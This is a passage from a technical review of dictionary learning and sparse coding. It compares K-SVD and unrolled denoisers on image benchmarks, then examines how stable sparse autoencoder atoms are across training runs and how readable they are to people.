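where 255 is the brightest grey value. Noise with σ = 25 gives a mean squared error of 625, so the noisy photograph itself scores about 20.2 dB. One extra decibel means about a fifth less squared error, and a tenth of a decibel means about 2% less. Most of the differences below are a few tenths.

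### K-SVD denoising

Elad and Aharon turned K-SVD into a denoiser in 2006, and for a short while it was among the best. Scetbon, Elad and Milanfar (2019), in *Deep K-SVD Denoising*, set out how it works:

1. Cut the noisy image into patches of 8 by 8 pixels, one for every position, so that neighbouring patches overlap almost completely.
2. Use OMP to find a sparse code for each patch over a dictionary of 256 atoms. Stop adding atoms once the squared error falls below 1.15 × 64σ².
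3. Multiply each code by the dictionary to get a cleaned patch.
4. Put the cleaned patches back in place and average them, giving some weight to the noisy image too.

The expected squared length of the noise in a patch is 64σ², so the search stops when the unexplained part is about as large as the expected noise. This removes noise because noise spreads evenly over all 64 dimensions of a patch, while the structure of a photograph fits into a few atoms. Fitting a patch with four atoms fixed in advance would keep only 4/64 of the noise energy on average. OMP keeps somewhat more because it sometimes selects an atom that happens to match the noise. The averaging then reduces the noise further, because each pixel has up to 64 estimates whose errors partly differ.

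The dictionary can be learned from a large collection of clean patches, which makes it universal, or from the noisy image itself. In the second case, K-SVD starts from cosine waves and runs for ten rounds on the image's own patches, so no clean images are required. On BSD68, a standard set of 68 test photographs, the universal dictionary scored 28.28 dB at σ = 25 and the image-adapted one scored 28.32 dB.

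### Training the dictionary for the task

K-SVD learns atoms that reconstruct patches sparsely, but these are not necessarily the best atoms for removing noise. Scetbon and colleagues therefore trained the entire procedure by backpropagation on pairs of noisy and clean images. They replaced OMP with an unrolled network of seven ISTA steps. OMP's stopping rule adapts to each patch, while ISTA needs a penalty λ, so they added a small ordinary network that predicts λ from the patch. They also made the averaging weights trainable and allowed several rounds of denoising.

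These results are for BSD68 at σ = 25. BM3D and WNNM are classical methods that process similar patches together. DnCNN is a 17-layer convolutional network, and NLRNet is a recurrent network that also compares distant parts of the image.

| Method | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|
| K-SVD, universal dictionary | 28.28 |
| K-SVD, image-adapted dictionary | 28.32 |
| BM3D | 28.57 |
| WNNM | 28.83 |
| Deep K-SVD, 8×8 patches, 256 atoms, one round | 28.76 |
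| Deep K-SVD, 8×8 patches, 256 atoms, three rounds | 28.96 |
| Deep K-SVD, 16×16 patches, 1,024 atoms, two rounds | 29.07 |
| DnCNN | 29.23 |
| NLRNet | 29.41 |

The best trained version closed about four-fifths of the gap between K-SVD and DnCNN. DnCNN's squared error was still about 4% lower than the trained version's, and NLRNet's was 7% to 8% lower. So most of K-SVD's deficit came from how it chose its atoms and from the rest of its procedure, rather than from having explicit atoms.

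Scetbon and colleagues also report that their network has about 45,000 parameters, against 554,000 for DnCNN and 330,000 for NLRNet. The comparison is misleading because the version that scored 29.07 dB can't be that small. Its dictionary alone has 256 × 1,024 = 262,144 entries. Their formula gives 524,673 parameters for one round of that version, nearly as many as DnCNN, and the second round adds another network for λ. The formula gives 32,865 for one round with the smaller patches, so 45,000 roughly fits the versions that scored 28.76 to 28.96 dB. The versions with small dictionaries therefore scored about 0.3 to 0.5 dB below DnCNN.

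It was also slower than DnCNN. On a 256 by 256 image, the small version with three rounds took 0.10 seconds on a graphics processor, while DnCNN took 0.0045 seconds. Scetbon and colleagues think a better implementation could be much faster. Both methods are already much faster than classical K-SVD, which took 65 seconds.

### Dense codes

Training for the task changed the codes as well as the score. The new atoms were smaller and more edge-like than K-SVD's, and the network used many more of them per patch, sometimes more than the patch had pixels. A code with that many active atoms could reconstruct almost any patch, even pure noise, and the uniqueness theorems do not cover it.

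Scetbon and colleagues reply that dense codes don't contradict the sparse model. They trained the network to minimise the mean squared error. The estimate with the lowest expected squared error is the probability-weighted average of the clean patches that could have produced the noisy one, and an average of sparse codes is usually dense.

Suppose a clean patch is either 5 times atom A or 5 times atom B, where the two atoms are at right angles, and that A is 70% likely given the noisy patch. Choosing A gives a squared error of zero if it is right and 50 if it is wrong, so the expected squared error is 15. The weighted average, 3.5 times A plus 1.5 times B, has an expected squared error of 10.5, so the better estimate uses two atoms even though every possible clean patch uses one.

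This explains why a good denoiser might have dense codes, but those codes are harder to read. A coefficient of 1.5 on atom B could mean that B is weakly present, or that B has a 30% chance of being strongly present. The argument also doesn't show that the trained network computes such an average. With an overcomplete dictionary, many codes give the same cleaned patch, and the training loss depends only on the patch.

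One can still print the atoms and say what each stage of the network is for. But the model no longer describes each patch with a short list of atoms, which was the main attraction of a sparse code. The part that predicts λ is also an ordinary network, and in the smallest version it has about half of all the parameters.

*Deep Unrolled Recovery in Sparse Biological Imaging* (Ben Sahel, Bryan and colleagues, 2021) makes the same concession about unrolled networks in microscopy. Once trained, they no longer explicitly solve the sparse coding problem they came from, and their weights may be less interpretable than the original algorithm's. The paper adds that one such network learned filters shaped like the microscope's blur, which are easier to understand than what ordinary networks learn. *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (2026) still credits unrolling with overcoming the lack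 of interpretability in conventional networks. This seems too generous, given that Deep K-SVD's codes are dense. Unrolling guarantees a readable sequence of operations, but the readability of the codes has to be checked separately.

### A dictionary learned from one image

Scetbon and colleagues also compared the methods on Set12, a collection of twelve familiar test pictures. The trained version, with small patches and three rounds, beat both forms of K-SVD on every picture except Barbara, a photograph of a woman surrounded by finely striped cloth.

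| Noise level σ | K-SVD, universal | K-SVD, learned from Barbara | Deep K-SVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 30.58 | 32.44 | 32.22 |
| 25 | 27.61 | 29.77 | 29.36 |
| 50 | 24.04 | 25.78 | 25.73 |

At σ = 25, learning the atoms from the noisy picture itself gained 2.16 dB over the universal dictionary, compared with an average gain of 0.04 dB on BSD68. Stripes like these are rare in a general collection of photographs, so a universal dictionary has few atoms for them, but they fill so much of this picture that ten rounds of K-SVD can learn them despite the noise. Supervised training on other images can't provide this kind of adaptivity.

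The evidence for this advantage is one picture out of twelve, and the advantage nearly disappears under strong noise, which leaves less of the stripes to learn from. Networks can also adapt to single images. Scetbon and colleagues took their trained network's output for another picture, Starfish, used it in place of the clean image, and trained for a few more minutes, which gained 0.26 dB. Elad and colleagues describe using the same method with a different denoiser, where it substantially improved results on astronomical images and scanned documents. The old K-SVD still stands out because it needed no clean training images, which matters where nobody can collect them.

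### Letting similar patches share atoms

K-SVD codes every patch separately, although a photograph usually contains many similar ones, such as pieces of the same wall. Lecouat, Ponce and Mairal (2020), in *Fully Trainable and Interpretable Non-Local Sparse Models for Image Restoration*, use this by encouraging similar patches to have the same active atoms. Let $u_j$ be the list of an atom's coefficients across a group of similar patches. Instead of thresholding each coefficient separately, the method shrinks the whole list:

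$$u_j\leftarrow\max\left(1-\frac{\lambda}{\|u_j\|_2},\,0\right)u_j .$$

In a group of four patches with λ = 4, an atom with coefficients (3, 3, 3, 3) has a Euclidean norm of 6, so it survives as (1, 1, 1, 1). An atom with coefficients (4, 0, 0, 0) has a norm of 4 and is removed. An ordinary threshold high enough to remove the 4 would also have removed every 3. Keeping the first atom and removing the second is usually right because real structure, unlike noise, tends to recur in similar patches. Assigning patches to fixed groups would block backpropagation, so Lecouat and colleagues use gradual similarity weights and update them as the image gets cleaner.

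On BSD68 at σ = 25, GroupSC scored 29.20 dB with 68,000 parameters, nearly matching DnCNN, which scored 29.22 dB with 556,000. Without the sharing, the same design scored 28.90 dB. GroupSC scored higher than DnCNN under weak noise (37.95 against 37.68 dB at σ = 5) and slightly lower under strong noise (26.17 against 26.23 dB at σ = 50). NLRNet scored higher than both at σ = 25, with 29.41 dB, but was about ten times slower than a light version of GroupSC.

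The results on other tasks were at least as good:

| Task | GroupSC | Deep network |
|---|---|---|
| Colour denoising, σ = 25 | 31.44 dB, 119,000 parameters | 31.31 dB, 668,000 parameters (colour DnCNN) |
| Colour denoising, σ = 30 | 30.58 dB, 119,000 parameters | 30.73 dB, 8.96 million parameters (RNAN) |
| Removing strong JPEG artefacts | 29.61 dB | 29.40 dB (DnCNN-3) |

Here the parameter count is sound. Three matrices of 81 by 256 entries, for patches of 9 by 9 pixels, account for 62,208 parameters, and thresholds account for most of the rest. (The same comparison lists Deep K-SVD with 45,000 parameters and 29.07 dB, so the mistaken pairing has spread.)

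Differences of a tenth of a decibel deserve some caution, though. Lecouat and colleagues also list CSCnet, another unrolled dictionary network, which scored 28.93 dB when trained on the same images as GroupSC and 29.11 dB when trained on a larger set. That 0.18 dB gain is larger than the gap between Deep K-SVD and DnCNN.

GroupSC matched DnCNN's accuracy without an opaque network by adding a fact about photographs that people can state in a sentence. This is the best evidence here that explicit atoms need not reduce accuracy much. But GroupSC's atoms are less explicit than K-SVD's. Plain ISTA uses one dictionary throughout, apart from a step size, while GroupSC uses one matrix to compute the residual, a second to update the coefficients, and a third to reconstruct the cleaned patch. Lecouat and colleagues separated the third because the ℓ1 penalty shrinks coefficients too much. As a result,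 the pattern that activates a coefficient can differ from the pattern that coefficient adds to the patch, and a reader who prints only one of them may misjudge what the atom does.

### What mathematicians felt they had lost

In *Deep, Deep Trouble*, an essay in SIAM News, Elad (2017) says that denoising had attracted decades of work from harmonic analysis, differential equations and statistics. In 2012, Burger, Schuler and Harmeling trained a neural network on pairs of noisy and clean images and did better than any known algorithm. Elad writes that a company that needs a denoiser should be pleased, but that removing noise had been only a small part of the earlier researchers' motivation. They wanted to understand images, and a good model of images would have many other uses.

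Elad thought deep learning mostly lacked mathematical elegance and gave little understanding of the solution or the data. Image researchers viewed it with "mixed feelings of disgust and envy". In his essay, Elad asked whether they should keep to their rigorous methods even if the results were worse, or combine the two traditions. He chose to combine them, and Deep K-SVD was one of the later attempts to do so.

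The essay is good evidence of how the field felt, but it doesn't identify any ability the field lost. In their later survey, Elad and colleagues say that a black-box denoiser can't be adapted to other tasks, such as separating two mixed images, and that nobody can probe it to learn why it failed on part of a picture. The first complaint is only partly convincing, since they also explain how to use almost any good denoiser, black box or not, to sharpen blurred images and even generate new ones. The second is more serious, but it would also be hard to diagnose a failure from a code with dozens of active atoms.

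The survey concedes that, on performance, deep networks leave "no competitive room for the classical alternatives" and that decades of work on hand-built image models have largely become obsolete. It also argues that the networks still use some of the old ideas. Convolutions use the fact that nearby pixels matter most, ReLU makes activations sparse, and attention layers compare similar patches.

### Comparisons since 2024

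DnCNN is itself an old network now, so the 2019 and 2020 results are too dated for choosing a denoiser today. Newer work has moved in several directions, and the drawbacks of explicit atoms depend on which one a designer follows.

The model in *Learning of Patch-Based Smooth-Plus-Sparse Models for Image Reconstruction* (Ducotterd, Neumayer and Unser, 2024) stays closest to a classical dictionary. It represents each 13-by-13-pixel patch with 120 unpenalised atoms for smooth shading and 200 penalised atoms for detail. It is trained on pairs of noisy and clean images, as in Deep K-SVD, but its search for codes runs until it converges instead of stopping after a few steps. The codes therefore still solve a stated optimisation problem, at least locally. The better of two versions beat K-SVD and BM3D on BSD68. The strongest competitor, DRUNet, has about 32 million parameters, 600 times as many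 as this model. The model always did better than the classical methods, and sometimes better than the deep ones, across denoising, enlarging images and reconstructing MRI scans.

All the detail atoms have the same length, so each atom's penalty shows how readily the model uses it, and one can sort the atoms by penalty. Rotating the smooth atoms among themselves, however, leaves the model unchanged, as in the linear hidden layer that mixed "dog" with "red", so a picture of a single smooth atom means little.

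Denoisers lose far more accuracy with atoms from formulas than with learned atoms. *Phase-Aware Wavelet-Based-Scattering Encoder-Decoder for Dense Predictions* (2026) reports 27.41 dB on BSD68 at σ = 25 for a denoiser built on fixed wavelets. In the same comparison, DnCNN scored 29.27, the more recent SwinIR-M 29.50, and a network with learned wavelets 29.61. The designers present the loss as a deliberate trade for interpretability and a guaranteed limit on how much the output can change when the input changes. That guarantee may be worth having, but interpretability alone does not explain a loss of this size, because K-SVD had printable atoms and sparse codes in 2006 and scored almost a decibel more.

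Other designs keep the atoms and add ordinary network parts around them. In *Learning spatially adaptive sparsity level maps for arbitrary convolutional dictionaries* (2026), a convolutional network decides how strongly to penalise each atom at each place in the image. A user can swap in another dictionary, even one of a different size, without retraining, and results on scans of living subjects were comparable to those of other methods. The user can see which atoms the model allowed at each place, but not why the convolutional network allowed them there. *Deep Equilibrium Convolutional Sparse Coding for Hyperspectral Image Denoising* (2025) combines a dictionary with attention and a Swin Transformer, a network that relates distant parts of an image. Both additions improved the denoising of images with many colour bands, and adding more atoms generally did too.

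A network can also generate the dictionary itself. *A deep dictionary network-based foundation model for ultra-low-dose CT denoising* (2026) replaces fixed atoms with several layers of atoms that a network generates for each scan, so that they can adapt to different anatomy. The network also generates a separate matrix for the encoder. K-SVD learned new atoms for Barbara too, but it used a known algorithm with a stated objective rather than a trained network. Because the generated atoms change from scan to scan, a radiologist can't study one dictionary and recognise it in every scan.

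Ordinary denoisers have turned out to be less opaque than Elad feared. In *Elucidating the representation of images within an unconditional diffusion model denoiser*, Kadkhodaie, Mallat and Simoncelli (2025) examined a UNet, a common type of convolutional network, trained only to minimise squared error. They averaged each channel of its middle block over the image, which gave a vector of 512 numbers per picture. Only a small fraction of these numbers were active for any one picture, and the vector's direction changed little as the noise grew stronger. Some channels responded to most images, while others were selective. The pictures that activated four of the selective channels most strongly showed dog faces, birds on branches, regular lattices and large cylindrical objects.

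Unlike atoms, these channels cannot be added up to rebuild the picture. Kadkhodaie and colleagues had to run the whole network repeatedly to generate images that matched a given set of channel values. The channels' labels, like that of the Golden Gate Bridge atom, are based on the examples that activate them most, and groups of images with similar channel values only partly matched object categories. Still, nobody had trained this network to have sparse or readable channels, while Deep K-SVD began with a sparse code and lost it in training.

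## Checking whether a second training run gives the same atoms

SAE training begins with random weights, so a run with a different random seed may never produce a given atom. Yet people who label an atom usually take it to be a property of the data or of the network under study. The simplest way to check whether an atom reappears is to train again with a different seed. Unlike the recovery theorems, this test needs no assumptions about how the data arose, so researchers can use it on a real language model.

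### The procedure

1. Train two dictionaries on the same data with the same settings but different random seeds.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between every atom of one dictionary and every atom of the other. Pair the atoms one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
3. Report the average similarity of the pairs, and the share of pairs above a threshold, usually 0.7.
4. Encode the same inputs with both dictionaries, put the coefficients in matching order, and compare which atoms are active and how strongly.

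The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method, finds the pairing with the highest total similarity. Taking the closest pair first can give a lower total. Suppose atom A has similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 with the two atoms of the other run, while atom B has 0.8 and 0.1. Giving A its closest match leaves B with 0.1, but the other pairing gives both of them 0.8.

A similarity of 0.7 is a fairly loose standard for calling two atoms the same, since it allows an angle of about 45 degrees. It is still far beyond chance, because two random directions in 768 dimensions almost never have a similarity above 0.2.

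The average similarity and the share of close matches can differ widely for the same two dictionaries. If 42% of the pairs matched perfectly and the rest had a similarity of 0.65, the average would be 0.80, but only 42% of the pairs would exceed a threshold of 0.7. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) therefore reports three measures: the average similarity of each atom to its closest counterpart, the share of atoms for which that similarity exceeds 0.7, and a stricter share that also requires the encoder's vectors to match.

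The codes need their own comparison because a label such as "Golden Gate Bridge" is a claim about when an atom is active, which depends on the encoder as well as the atom. The atoms still have to be matched first, because the coefficients from the two runs have no common order.

### How much two runs share

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) applied the strict measure to TopK SAEs. Two runs on Pythia-160M, a small research language model, shared 42% of their 32,768 atoms, although both saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. On the larger Llama 3 8B, two runs with about 131,000 atoms shared 30%. The pairs fell into two groups, close matches and "orphans" whose assigned partner was mostly unrelated. Even with nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a run's atoms appeared in no other run.

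Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic. Their TopK SAEs, also on Pythia-160M, reached an average similarity of 0.80, and they argue that researchers should routinely report this number. Their dictionaries were half as large, with 16,384 atoms, and described the residual stream instead of the output of a feedforward layer. Paulo and Belrose found that smaller dictionaries agree more, so size probably explains part of the gap. The two papers also measure agreement differently, but that can't explain the whole gap, because about 83% of Song and colleagues' pairs had a similarity above 0.58. Song and colleagues also tried several settings and kept the one with the highest consistency, so 0.80 is a tuned result and an untuned SAE may do worse.

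Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B trained on 50 million and 500 million activations. The measured agreement depended heavily on the criterion. Matching by encoder vectors and matching by atoms selected the same counterpart for 83% of the atoms, but only 29% also passed the 0.7 threshold. A counterpart below the threshold may represent something unrelated. In another of their comparisons, an atom for medical topics was matched with one for mathematical expressions and code. Training on less data hardly affected reconstruction, so similar reconstruction is poor evidence of similar atoms.

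Researchers also disagree about which SAEs are most repeatable. Song and colleagues favour TopK, while Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with an L1 penalty. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. They called an atom stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. With 64 active atoms per token, 52% of the atoms were stable and 10% unstable. An L1 SAE with about as many active atoms had 81% stable and almost none unstable, but it explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK. The L1 SAEs of Song and colleagues had many rarely active atoms, which lowered their average similarity because rare atoms are less repeatable in general. In their TopK SAEs, the average similarity rose from 0.51 for the rarest atoms to 0.96 for the most common.

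Longer training makes the atoms more stable across runs, but only up to a point. In the GPT-2 experiments, the unstable share levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion tokens. Allowing many atoms to be active per token makes them less stable. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that 64% of atoms recurred in all three runs on Pythia-70M with 64 active atoms per token, but only 3% did with 256. With 256, most of the atoms were hardly ever active.

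Lim and colleagues also compared the atoms' coefficients over the same text. When an atom recurred, its coefficients had a median correlation of 0.90 with those of its match, compared with 0.03 or less for the next-closest atom. Atoms that match in direction therefore tend to be active on the same tokens.

For people who can't do several runs, the researchers trained a classifier to predict an atom's stability from six statistics of a single run. Given one stable and one unstable atom, it ranked the stable one higher about 87% of the time. The best single statistic was how close an atom was to its ten nearest neighbours. Atoms with closer neighbours were more stable, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. The classifier also worked on larger Pythia models and, less well, on GPT-2. Fitting the classifier still requires training several SAEs on one network.

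### Stable atoms with unstable codes

Nelson and colleagues prove that an input can have different codes even if every training run learns the same dictionary. A small version of their construction has the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1)/√5 and (1, 2)/√5, and each code can use at most two of them. The point (3, 3) equals 3 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0, 1). It also equals √5 × (2, 1)/√5 + √5 × (1, 2)/√5. Both codes are exact and equally sparse, but they share no atoms. Two training runs could therefore learn the same four atoms while their encoders used different pairs for the same point.

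The theorem shows only that such a dictionary exists, which is a weaker claim than the paper's summary that SAEs are highly unstable in theory. All the atoms in the construction lie in a space with no more dimensions than the sparsity budget, so any point in that space can be rebuilt in many ways. A real dictionary may be much more stable, so its stability has to be measured.

Nelson and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M with 4,096 atoms, 40 of them active per token. The average similarity of matched atoms was 0.81, about as high as Song and colleagues had reached. But the overlap between the sets of active atoms was only 0.40 (intersection over union), so roughly 23 of the 40 active atoms were the same and the other 17 or so changed with the seed. Some of this change must come from atoms without a good match, so the result is not a clean example of the theorem. The result is also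 compatible with the high correlation that Lim and colleagues found, because they looked only at atoms that recurred.

### Identifiable sparse autoencoders

Nelson and colleagues blame three properties of ordinary SAEs, and they change each one.

First, SAEs learn opposed pairs of atoms because their coefficients can't be negative. AbsTopK, which replaces TopK, keeps the $k$ coefficients with the largest absolute values and preserves their signs, so one atom can represent both directions.

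The second is poor conditioning: atoms used together overlap too much, which makes the codes unstable under noise. The remedy is the weaker form of restricted isometry mentioned earlier. Take the codes of two random inputs, and let $S$ be the set of atoms active in either. The approximate isometry condition requires the restricted isometry inequality to hold only for codes that use no atoms outside such a set. To encourage this during training, they add the penalty

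$$\mathcal R(S)=\frac1{|S|}\sum_{i\ne j\in S}(d_i^\top d_j)^2 .$$

This is the overlap penalty that designers already used for whole dictionaries, applied only to atoms that compete for the same input. In practice, $S$ contains the $2k$ atoms with the largest readings for one input. For the atoms (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the penalty is 0.36 if they compete and 0 if they never do.

The third is the single-pass encoder, which they replace with an unrolled encoder of five steps.

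They also prove that if two SAEs satisfy the approximate condition, rebuild every input with an error of at most ε, and are given inputs with enough variety in both the combinations of atoms and their coefficients, then their dictionaries and codes agree up to order and sign, with differences that shrink to zero as ε does. While translating the proof into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, they found that one assumption about variety was too weak and strengthened it. With real activations the error is well above zero, so the theorem is a reason to try these changes but doesn't usefully guarantee the result.

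Each row of results below adds one change to the previous row. The error is for inputs scaled to length 1, and the overlap is again between the sets of active atoms.

| SAE | Pythia-160M: error | Atom similarity | Overlap | DINOv2: error | Atom similarity | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.217 | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.235 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
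| With isometry penalty | 0.179 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.237 | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| With five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.191 | 0.81 | 0.36 |

No variant improved both reconstruction and overlap. On Pythia, allowing negative coefficients raised the number of shared active atoms from about 23 to 31 out of 40, but it also raised reconstruction error by 7%. The isometry penalty then lowered the overlap on Pythia and raised it on DINOv2. The penalty did improve the Pythia dictionaries in one sense, because the codes' overlap rose from 0.40 to 0.47 when OMP computed them, but the SAE's own encoder didn't benefit.

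The five-step encoder had near-perfect results on artificial data. On both networks, it cut the error by 11% to 12% relative to TopK but had the lowest overlap. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training gets stuck in different solutions. AbsTopK alone looks like the best choice here for someone who mainly wants repeatable codes from a language model.

### Keeping atoms inside the data

*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) applies the convex hull constraint to SAEs. Each atom has to be a weighted average of data points, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. This leaves two runs less room to differ, because both must build their atoms from the same data points. For the four points in the K-SVD example, half of (7, 6) plus half of (9, 2) gives (8, 4), which has the same direction as the atom K-SVD learned. No average of the four points has the direction (0, −1), because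 all of their second entries are positive.

Using hundreds of millions of points as the material would be impractical, so the method first reduces them to 32,000 cluster centres. A relaxed version also lets each atom move a short distance outside the hull:

$$D=WC+\Lambda .$$

In this formula, the atoms are the rows of $D$, the cluster centres are the rows of $C$, $W$ holds the weights, and $\Lambda$ is the small correction. On DINOv2 activations, the average similarity between runs rose from 0.54 for a TopK SAE to 0.93, while the explained variance barely changed, from 89.5% to 89.3%. Two variants of NMF were just as stable but explained only 67% and 55% of the variance.

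This is a large gain for almost no loss, but there are two reasons for caution. First, the atoms became much more alike, with mutual coherence rising from 0.73 to 0.97, and similar atoms are easier to match. Second, the published pseudocode starts $W$ as an identity matrix, which makes the starting atoms equal to the first cluster centres. If different runs use the same centres, the test no longer varies the starting atoms, which cause most of the differences between runs. The atoms do seem useful. On images that combined four known objects, the best single atom for each object detected it with 94% accuracy, against 81% for TopK. All of these experiments used vision models.

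### What an unstable atom means

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses. Nelson and colleagues object that if two SAEs suggest different mechanisms for the same model, they can't both be right. That is true if we claim that each dictionary's atoms are the model's own parts, but two different dictionaries can both describe the activations accurately. For example, the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1) describe a plane exactly as well as the same two atoms rotated by 45 degrees.

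Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence that much of the instability is of this kind. They made artificial data from 100 features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs found the plane, but its 20 features reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 reappeared in nearly every run. In GPT-2, the unstable atoms also occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and the main directions of one run's unstable atoms fitted another run's well. Removing unstable atoms harmed the model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

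Other atoms may be unstable because the dictionary has too many atoms or too few. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 atoms on data with 80 true features. Each run matched the true features with an average similarity of 0.95, but the runs matched one another at only 0.77 because they had learned different near-copies of those features. A dictionary that is too small has to leave features out, and different runs may leave out different ones. This could explain why some orphans are readable. Paulo and Belrose found one that was active on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. Its description predicted its activity well, but the second run had no similar atom. Failing to find an atom for a concept in one dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

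Instability can also mean that the model had no learned features to find. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, hardly any atoms were stable, but automatically written descriptions of the atoms could still score well, so a plausible label would not have revealed the problem.

Recurrence across runs also doesn't show that atoms reflect the structure of the data. A Fourier dictionary is identical every time, whether or not sine waves have anything to do with the data. Lamsiyah and colleagues make the more general point that recurrence doesn't validate what a feature means. Many of these tests also kept the order of the training data fixed. Lim and colleagues think this makes atoms easier to match, so the reported figures may be too high.

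A claim that a particular atom is a unit of the model's computation needs a stability test, while an atom used as a detector can be judged by how well it detects. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting stability alongside reconstruction error and describing SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition. Researchers who need stable atoms can also pool several runs. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the atoms most likely to reappear and briefly trained a new SAE from them, which explained almost as much variance as before.

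### Separately trained networks

Hidden units also differ between training runs. In Godfrey and colleagues' experiment with joined image networks, reordering and rescaling the units was not quite enough to make one network's layers fit another's. But retraining a dictionary changes only the description of a network, not the network itself. A unit that responds to dog faces is part of its network even if no other network has one, whereas an atom that appears in only one of nine dictionaries for the same activations is partly a product of how that dictionary was trained.

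In both cases, larger structures seem to recur more reliably than single units or atoms. Ghosh and colleagues cite work by Lan and colleagues in which the spaces spanned by SAE features were similar even across different language models. The evidence for networks in general is mixed. Lim and colleagues describe a recent study by Gröger and colleagues that recalibrated the usual similarity measures. After recalibration, most of the apparent convergence between whole representations disappeared, but inputs that were close neighbours in one network still tended to be close neighbours in another.

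Repeating the training is also easier for an SAE than for a large language model. Nelson and colleagues needed only four to five hours to train each SAE on Pythia-160M, while few people can afford to train a large language model twice.

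## Testing whether people can read the atoms

People may be unable to interpret an atom even if it reappears in every training run, and a plausible label may be wrong. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat an atom's label as a hypothesis about its behavior. They consider the label weakly supported if it rests only on selected examples that activate the atom. Support is stronger if the label predicts the atom's activity on new examples, and stronger still if it holds up against close negatives and distinguishes the atom from similar ones.

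A thorough test has four steps:

1. Collect inputs that activate the atom, both strongly and weakly, and write a description from some of them.
2. Give only the description to a person or a language model, who then predicts which unseen inputs activate the atom. Include close negatives, which resemble the activating inputs but leave the atom at zero.
3. Find other atoms that are active on similar inputs, and check whether the description fits them equally well.
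4. Repeat the test with a random network or a random dictionary, to see how well labels score when there is little or nothing learned to describe.

A passage about soup is an easy negative for the Golden Gate Bridge atom. Passages about the Bay Bridge or Golden Gate Park are much harder, and if the atom were active on them too, its label would be too narrow. The choice of negatives depends on what the label claims about the atom. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that an atom for a grammatical property should stay active when the words change but the grammar doesn't, while an atom for a particular word doesn't have to.

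A vague description of an atom can score very well on a test if the passages that don't activate the atom are easy to rule out. Suppose a description fits every passage that activates the atom and 5% of all other passages. If a test has equal numbers of each kind of passage, someone who follows the description will be right 97.5% of the time. But if the atom is active on only one in 1,000 passages of ordinary text, about 98% of the passages that fit the description don't activate it.

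### Experiments with human readers

*The Interpretable Dictionary in Sparse Coding* (Kim, Onweller and colleagues, 2020), an early comparison between a dictionary and an ordinary network, used no independent readers. Kim and colleagues wanted to explain charts to people who cannot see them. They trained a convolutional dictionary and a convolutional autoencoder on the same 1,000 line graphs, bar charts and similar graphics. Each model learned 128 patterns of 16 by 16 pixels. In the dictionary, active atoms suppress similar ones until the code settles. The autoencoder computes each filter's response independently, and its filters became recognisable only after Kim and colleagues added noise to the training images.

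For one patch of a chart, the dictionary used 5 atoms, while all 128 of the autoencoder's filters responded. Two of those filters, one resembling a red line and the other a blue line, had nearly identical responses across the chart, while the corresponding atoms were active only where the chart matched them. The average cross-correlation between responses was 29.54 for the dictionary and 420.80 for the autoencoder. These numbers mostly confirm that sparse coding produces sparse, selective codes. The evidence that people can read the atoms comes from Kim and colleagues, who looked at them and could name what they saw.

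*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) reports three online experiments, with 481 participants in total, on whether people can read the atoms. On each trial, a participant saw nine images on the right that strongly activated a neuron or an atom, nine contrasting images on the left, and two new images in the middle. The participant had to choose the new image that shared a pattern with those on the right, so guessing would be right half the time. Each participant did 40 trials, either all with neurons or all with atoms.

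The neurons came from two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16, 80 from each. To get a matching atom for each neuron, Colin and colleagues took the 300 images that activated the neuron most. They used NMF to learn ten non-negative atoms from the layer's activations on those images and kept the atom that was most often the strongest.

In the first experiment, if the left-hand images showed monkeys, for example, a participant could reject a new picture of a monkey without recognising any pattern in the right-hand images. For the other two experiments, Colin and colleagues therefore chose left-hand images from the same categories as the right-hand images or from related ones.

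| Experiment | Network | Matched categories | Accuracy with neurons | Accuracy with atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | ResNet50 | No | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| II | ResNet50 | Yes | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| III | VGG16 | Yes | 77.1% | 81.5% |

Participants did significantly better with atoms every time, and closing the loophole widened the gap for ResNet50 to 8.9 percentage points. The atoms were also at least as important as the neurons to the networks' classifications, so the gain in readability did not come from choosing patterns that the networks don't use.

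Accuracy with atoms rose with layer depth, and the correlation was 0.35 in ResNet50 and 0.38 in VGG16. For neurons, the correlations were only 0.09 and 0.24, and neither was significant after correction for multiple tests. Colin and colleagues conclude that the advantage of atoms grows in deeper layers. This is plausible, but in VGG16 the correlations for atoms and neurons are close enough that chance could explain the difference.

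The experiments are good evidence that people recognise the pattern behind an atom more easily than the pattern behind a neuron. It is less clear how far the result extends to SAEs with thousands of atoms, because each dictionary here had only ten atoms and described the images that activated one neuron. Colin and colleagues checked the trials of the second experiment and found that matching the categories had only partly closed the loophole. Recognising a pattern is also easier than describing it well enough to predict what the atom does on new images.

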